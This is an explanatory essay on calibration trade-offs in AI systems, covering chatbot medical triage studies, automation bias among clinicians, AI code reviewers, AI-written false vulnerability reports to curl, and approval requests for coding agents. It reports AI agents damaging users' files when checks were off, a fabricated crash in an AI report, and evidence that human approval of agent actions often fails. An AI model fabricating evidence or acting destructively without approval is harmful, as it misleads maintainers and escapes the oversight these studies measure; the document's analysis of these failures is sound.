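Severely injured patients are more likely to survive in a hospital that specialises in trauma. The American College of Surgeons cites studies in which mortality at Level I trauma centres, the most fully equipped kind, was 20% lower in hospital and 25% lower within a year than at non-trauma hospitals. The College therefore wants ambulance services to take no more than 5% of severely injured patients to non-trauma hospitals. It accepts that 25% to 35% of patients without severe injuries will go to a trauma centre unnecessarily, because most of them lose little by going there.

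Suppose an accident injures 1,000 people, 100 of them severely. A service at the upper limit of both targets misses five severe injuries and needlessly sends 315 other patients to the trauma centre, or 63 for every severe injury it misses.

Over-triage becomes dangerous when beds and staff run short. In the example, 410 patients arrive at the trauma centre, 95 of them severely injured. If the centre can treat only 200 and takes them in no particular order, it will treat about 46 of the 95. If a stricter rule sent only 80 of the severely injured and 90 of the others, the centre could treat all 80. Real trauma teams sort patients again on arrival, so fewer severely injured patients go untreated, but this takes staff time. Emergency departments face a milder version of this problem every day. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research that links crowding there to delayed care and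 worse outcomes.

The College sets unequal targets for the two errors without distorting anyone's estimate of risk. A paramedic who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a severe injury can take him to the trauma centre without reporting it as 30%. If the centre fills up, the service can raise its threshold for sending patients there to 20%, and the estimates remain useful.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the checking threshold to emergency referrals. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, a patient should go to the emergency department once the chance of an emergency exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The threshold is one in eleven rather than one in ten because the harm of a missed emergency is counted here only beyond the burden of the visit itself.

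### The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health

People who ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor have to oversee it on their own. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot, in January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people used it every day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the product within days of its launch. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such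 as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency, and for half of the cases they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes with one correct level | Responses that were right | Responses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all over-triage |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
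| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all under-triage |

At the top and bottom of the scale, a system can err in only one direction, so the table cannot show whether ChatGPT Health was too cautious or too relaxed overall. The errors also differed in potential harm. For patients who could stay at home, ChatGPT Health mostly suggested a routine appointment and never the emergency department. It told the under-triaged emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which could be too late.

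The emergency figure covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In some of these, the chatbot identified a sign that the patient's breathing was failing but dismissed it, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, none of the chatbot's 128 responses were under-triaged.

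More information helped mainly with harmless complaints. When a vignette included test results and other findings, over-triage of patients who could stay at home fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people have laboratory results when they consult a chatbot, so the higher over-triage rate may be closer to what they would experience.

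Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner with a suicide helpline appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. A missing banner could therefore reassure some of the people at greatest risk. In the dot experiment, people found this kind of reversed signal much harder to learn than one that was always too high or too low.

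An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to choose one of four levels without letting it ask the patient any questions.

### How much the answer format matters

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes, using one variant of each instead of 16. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies among those variants. The researchers changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both.

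| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

With the patient's wording and a free-text answer, two AI judges had to assign each response one triage level, and they scored every under-triaged response as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these responses included advice to seek care the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test at home gave a high reading. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model did not have. Such an answer can be safer than a single-letter answer if the patient has a meter and understands the instruction, and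 less safe if she doesn't.

The physician who audited the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Since the asthma case produced most of the original under-triage, the 51.6% figure depends partly on a debatable standard. The effect of format also varied. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. The models generated new answers for each format, so these comparisons don't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the researchers scored it.

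### Separating the estimate from the decision

A chatbot that advises an emergency patient to stay home may have failed to recognize the danger, or may have recognized it but applied too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. Yamin and colleagues tested these explanations separately by asking models for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. They used the Mount Sinai vignettes and included GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health.

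All the models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but their decisions differed widely. ChatGPT Health had sent 48% of emergencies and about 10% of other cases to the emergency department. The other models, when not told how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, sent 94% to 100% of emergencies and 12% to 28% of other cases. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, with no increase in needless referrals.

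A lower threshold alone would normally also increase needless referrals. ChatGPT Health must therefore have had some other weakness, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. They could not rerun the original product, whose instructions and safeguards OpenAI has not published. The high AUROCs also depend on the same two conditions as the original emergency rate. When the researchers counted disputed cases and textbook emergencies as emergencies too, the AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

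Most of the models stated poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model still ranks patients well, a hospital could get the balance it wants between missed cases and false alarms without needing a model that exaggerates danger. It could review a sample of its own cases and choose the threshold that works best for that model. Telling the model how serious each kind of error is works less dependably. The smallest models barely changed their decisions unless they reasoned first, and Anthropic's models adjusted theirs in the right direction but by less than the instructions implied.

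A system can also use stated probabilities to decide when to keep asking questions. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. Given only basic details, the main complaint and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87. If the service accepted a 5% error rate, the model could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users. The rest would need to answer more questions, which takes time but does not send anyone to hospital needlessly.

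### Which way other chatbots err

Chatbots often give advice before they have enough information. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models patients' messages that revealed information in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of cases where that was the right next step. A system that recommends seeing a doctor can still be overconfident in this way, because it acts as though it had enough information to choose that advice.

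Older models tended to recommend too much care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The models were also more influenced than the physicians by the style of the patient's description. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language.

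Two later benchmarks found a different balance. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covered depression in older people.

| Topic and model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Respiratory, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
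| Respiratory, Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression, ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression, Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression, Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

All but one of these models under-triaged more often than they over-triaged, whereas the trauma targets allow more over-triage than under-triage. The percentages are shares of all responses, but the trauma limit applies only to severe cases. In the 50 high-risk respiratory responses from each model, under-triage was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Grok. No official target covers such questions, and 8% is only four responses. Still, a designer who considered a missed emergency much worse than a needless visit would want more over-triage and less under-triage than these models showed.

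In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than older models or physicians who wrote their own answers. The company's examples of failures include missed referrals but not unnecessary ones, so they do not show whether the model became better at recognising emergencies or only more cautious.

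Over-triage takes up hospital capacity only if patients follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. In one of the reviewed studies, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the tool's advice. In another, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. That 53% may include both patients who ignored a correct warning and patients who ignored a needless one, in unknown proportions.

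### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Doctors have training that most patients lack, but they can still accept an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

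| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of experienced radiologists too, though by less. The study compared accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones, so the differences include any help from the correct suggestions. Measuring the harm from wrong suggestions alone would require radiologists to read the same images without advice. The accuracy figures also count all mistakes equally, although a category that is too high may lead to a needless biopsy and one that is too low may leave a cancer untreated.

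In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The less experienced readers complied with the false alarms, whereas students in the alarm experiments grew sceptical after dozens of them. Each experience group had only three readers.

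Warnings and explanations may not protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant misled readers on hard cases but improved overall performance. Judging the tool only by its wrong advice would have missed that benefit.

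Language models raise a similar problem because they can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then saw a model's output and tried again. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with an estimated odds ratio of 46 and a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The AI also did not necessarily cause harm when an answer stayed the same, since the physician may have been wrong already.

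### Correct advice that clinicians do not use

Doctors also gain less from good advice than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

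Access to the model therefore raised the physicians' scores by only about two of a possible 16 points. They may have rejected correct suggestions, asked the model too little or asked it the wrong questions, and the overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Only rejecting correct suggestions is under-reliance in the strict sense. The model was from the GPT-4 generation, and later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors are also taught to use AI.

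*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

### The experiment that is missing

Most of these experiments deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Few test the effect of needless doubt, for instance by attaching low confidence to a correct diagnosis and counting how often clinicians reject it or order another test. Medical research therefore measures the harm of overconfidence far better than the harm of underconfidence.

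Scoring methods can create the same imbalance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed numerical risk estimates to residents (doctors in specialist training) who were assessing breast images. It counted automation bias when a resident's answer matched an incorrect AI suggestion. This measure cannot detect a resident who rejects a correct suggestion. The AI's explicit interpretation appeared beside each number, so the residents' errors cannot be attributed to the number alone.

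An experiment that examines only the AI's wrong answers leaves out cases where the AI was right but failed to correct a doctor's mistake. Those cases could be more common than cases where the AI misleads her, because an AI that is much more accurate than a doctor has more chances to correct her than to mislead her, as with the logic puzzles. Such an experiment can also overstate the harm that wrong advice would do in practice. Inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which happened on 12 of the last 40 images. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of images and readers responded the same way, its mistakes would lower their overall accuracy by three percentage points.

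A fair comparison would have to measure the effects of both overconfidence and underconfidence. Researchers could give doctors the same AI diagnoses and randomly assign each doctor to see stated confidence that is too high, accurate or too low. They would record the wrong diagnoses that doctors accepted, the right ones they rejected, the extra tests they ordered and the time they took. Li and colleagues did much of this with photographs of cities, but their participants could not order further tests, and their mistakes could not harm patients. A medical version would also have to run for weeks to show whether doctors start to ignore an underconfident AI's needless doubt.

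## AI code review

Software companies can observe how people treat an AI's warnings over months of real work, which the medical experiments could not show. When a programmer changes a program, a colleague usually reads the change before it takes effect, comments on any problems, and approves it or asks for corrections. An AI code reviewer reads the same change, sometimes along with the rest of the program, and posts its own comments. People then decide which comments to act on. Like the firm's duplicate checker, it can raise false alarms and miss real faults.

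### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real bugs, and recall is the share of real bugs that it finds. Suppose a week's changes contain 20 bugs, and a team can run its AI reviewer at either of two settings.

| | Noisy setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 40 | 10 |
| Real bugs found | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 24 | 2 |
| Bugs missed | 4 | 12 |
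| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

If comments carry no confidence figure, a developer's trust in any single one depends on the reviewer's precision.

Benchmarks often combine the two measures into one score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more to precision. With β = 1, both settings in the table score 0.53. With β = 2, the noisy setting scores 0.67 and the strict one 0.44, and with β = 0.5 the scores are reversed. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which scores AI review tools on public code, uses β = 1 by default because "pure precision rewards silence while pure recall rewards verbosity". But its rankings change materially with β, so a team can't say which tool is best until it decides how much worse a missed bug is than a false alarm.

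### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI chose precision. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the reviewer that the company runs on all its own code changes and offers to customers. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a bypassed reviewer protects nobody. In their account, a finding is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, which means that this quantity is above zero:

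P(correct) × S − k − P(incorrect) × F

Here S is what a real bug saves if someone catches it now, k is the cost of checking the finding, and F is the further damage a false alarm does. Solving for the chance of being right gives the lowest chance at which a finding is worth showing:

(k + F) / (S + F)

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 10 and a false alarm wastes 20 more, the AI reviewer should show findings with at least a 37.5% chance of being right (30/80). If catching the bug saves 600 minutes, about 5% is enough (30/620). If catching it saves less than the 10 minutes of checking, the bug isn't worth reporting even at 100% confidence. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

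Under these assumptions, the noisy setting in the table becomes the better choice once catching a bug saves more than about 93 minutes. If catching a bug saves 60 minutes, the strict setting gains the team 340 minutes a week and the noisy setting gains 80. If it saves 600 minutes, the strict setting gains 4,660 minutes a week and the noisy setting gains 8,720.

Without F, the formula is the checking rule from decision theory, and a 17% chance would be enough to justify showing the 60-minute bug. F more than doubles the required chance. It is also the hardest term to measure, because it covers lost trust as well as lost time, and false alarms are unlikely to all reduce trust by the same amount. One may briefly irritate a developer, while the fiftieth may lead them to switch the tool off and miss all its later findings. Trębacz and colleagues call the balance they struck "an opinionated guess"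 and let developers change it through written instructions.

The internet company Cloudflare also limits what its AI code reviewers report. Its first attempt produced vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The company then gave each of its specialised AI reviewers a list of things not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and had another model drop speculative findings. In 30 days, the system made 159,103 findings in 131,246 reviews, or about 1.2 per review. A single warning does not block a change, but a critical finding does, unless a human overrides it. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of changes. The total includes changes the system never tried to block, so the percentage doesn't show how often engineers thought a block was wrong.

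Both companies thus make the opposite trade-off from trauma surgeons and most alarm designers, who accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. Low recall is easier to accept in code review because tests or the human reviewer may still catch a bug the AI misses, and developers can fix many bugs after release. This reasoning holds only while human reviewers keep checking the code themselves.

Changing how readily a reviewer flags problems reduces one kind of error, missed problems or false alarms, but increases the other. A reviewer can also reduce both by getting better at telling real problems from harmless code. When Trębacz and colleagues let a model read the whole program and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

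OpenAI uses different priorities for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider oversensitivity acceptable. No developer has to investigate the false alarms, and the checker can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer intended. The researchers warn against using one checker for both purposes. A model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may become overly cautious, which would frustrate its users.

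### What developers do with the comments

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on AI-written code, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes may differ in other ways. The agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs, and these rates don't account for bugs the reviewer misses.

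In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gave figures for a system in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. It reported issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the reported issues as incorrect.

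The two companies' figures look very different partly because they measure different things. If a developer reads a comment and moves on, because it is either wrong or correct but trivial, that lowers OpenAI's figure but doesn't affect Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't directly measure precision, and Anthropic's may understate the error rate.

A code change made in response to an AI review comment does not prove that the comment was right. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One developer said that people had introduced problems by following AI comments that seemed plausible but made no sense.

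*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 public projects. Developers marked 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. The researchers caution that people can resolve a useless comment or leave a valuable one open.

Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and sorted them by what the developer said.

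| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 114 |
| Rejected it because the code was that way on purpose | 112 |
| Rejected it as incorrect | 67 |
| Other, such as postponing the work or disputing the need for it | 177 |

Developers rejected more comments because the AI didn't know their intentions than because it got its facts wrong. Even a more capable model would raise the first kind of false alarm unless someone told it about the project's design decisions. By the researchers' measure, 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made fix were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. The comments with fixes may have been more accurate, or just easier to accept.

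Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects merged 45.2% of changes that had comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Among 98 abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, 60% had comments that were mostly noise, judged by whether they mentioned serious problems such as crashes or security flaws. But the study did not measure noise in comments on the changes that projects accepted, so it cannot show that noise led people to abandon the others. Changes that no human reviewed may also have been less wanted from the start.

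Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company. Among those asked about AI comments on the changes they review, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, and 4% said they mostly ignored them. One interviewee expected people to ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been so noisy. The table gives the share of respondents who had each problem at least half the time.

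| Problem with AI review | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| It missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These developers complained of misses more often than of inaccurate comments, even though they could only report misses that someone had noticed. They suggested remedies for the other main problems but none for over-reliance. Using AI for review was also associated with slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers with too much to review may be quicker to adopt AI review.

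### Bugs the reviewer misses

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's data show how many bugs their reviewers miss. Measuring recall requires a count of all the bugs, including those nobody has found, but acceptance rates and error marks cover only what the reviewer flagged. A reviewer that reported one bug in ten, and only when it was certain, would do very well on both. At Anthropic, the share of changes that receive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show what share of the bugs those comments catch.

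OpenAI tested recall on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test can't include bugs that both that reviewer and the newer one miss. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. That is closer to the right evidence, but they give no figure.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured AI reviewers' recall on 584 known defects from real projects. It traced each defect to the change that introduced it and had the reviewers examine that change. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Bugs that a project accepted and discovered later are probably harder to spot than average, so recall on everyday bugs may be higher.

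Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose ten in every 100 changes contain a bug, and the AI finds a third of the bugs and raises no false alarms. A change that passes its review still has a 6.9% chance of containing a bug, down from 10%.

An AI reviewer that never raises a false alarm can still leave a team worse off if people check less because of it. Suppose 100 changes contain ten bugs, and the AI finds a third of them. A human reviewer who finds half of the bugs on her own leaves five. If she reviews just as carefully with the AI's help, and the two find bugs independently, about 3.3 remain. If she approves everything the AI passes, about 6.7 remain.

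AI comments may also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong things without making them less diligent. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who saw AI reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They didn't save time or become more confident in their reviews.

### The curl project

Maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have dealt with both false and accurate AI findings. The project used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws, and AI made such reports easy to write. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), examines an early false report. It described a flaw in a function that did not exist and included a made-up crash and debugging session as proof. He notes that such reports were polite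 and confident in tone.

Each report took far longer to check than to produce. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the curl project received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members.

LWN, a news site covering open-source software, describes several ways the curl project tried to stop the false reports. The project asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty.

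The false reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the change to about March. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described reports as typically accurate, though much too long. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months. It is hard to say how much of the change came from ending the bounty, which removed a reason to submit nonsense, and how much came from improvements in AI models.

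Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In October, it received about ten a day for a time, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week*. A plausible report also takes longer to assess than an obviously false one.

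Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that curl decided to handle reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October because its key maintainers were overloaded and outsiders could then help. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

AI tools can also miss vulnerabilities in code they report as clean, as happened with curl. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. By the next day, a system from the security company AISLE had produced 29 reports. AISLE counts six published vulnerabilities among its discoveries, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The company has an interest in the comparison, but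 Stenberg had posted the empty results before AISLE announced its findings.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
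| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 91% if any real problem counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. It correctly identified faults in the code but was overconfident that they threatened security. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Following the advice in the completely wrong finding would have created the flaw it reported.

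Users had also never run into most of the reported problems, so by OpenAI's formula, fixing them saved little. Stenberg writes that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. A team may therefore abandon a tool even when nearly all its findings are correct, if too few are worth the time it takes to check them.

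## Approval requests and escalation by AI agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, so it can delete work or publish private data before anyone has looked. Many agents therefore ask for approval before acting. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user then approves or denies the action.

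### Requests that don't point to the danger

An agent that asks before every action is as underconfident as it can be, and its requests don't help the user tell which actions are dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dangerous actions are rare. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 720 went beyond its preset limits and would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer denied seven of them. If the reviewer judged correctly, 99% of the requests would have been needless, about the same share as the alarms on the children's ward.

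The wording of a request may not help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent had run without asking, often because the user had turned requests off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

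Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure instead of trust. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability of approval requests, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

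### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers denied 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

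Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which gives the full breakdown.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' denials with the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, because testers denied only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

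Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue may explain this drop, but testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on, so most of the failure must have other causes. Testers may have been used to approving requests in their ordinary work, or may not have understood the commands. They also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects.

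Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. Each tester saw only one, so the drop comes from comparing different people. If the command appeared after a set time, for instance, testers who clicked through requests quickly would have answered more of them by then. The group with 50 or more requests would then have included more people who were careless from the start.

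No group received fewer requests, so the experiment cannot show whether asking less often would have made people more careful. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers and the check blocked. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones too. The company published the results when it made the check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the check comparing well.

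In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% of requests deserved a denial, as the OpenAI sample suggests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates measure different judgments. Still, people seem to pay more attention when a request covers a decision they care about. In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic reports that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy, not each step.

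According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have rules that let the agent run practically any command. Asking too often can therefore lead users to remove the checks, leaving the agent with as little oversight as if it never asked.

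### Whether fewer requests help

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) varied the number of approval requests. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI filter passed on to them, and a third set rules in advance for when the assistant should ask.

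| | Approve every action | AI filter | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The filter sent people all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so 70% of its requests should have been denied, compared with 39% when people had to review every action. People spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions.

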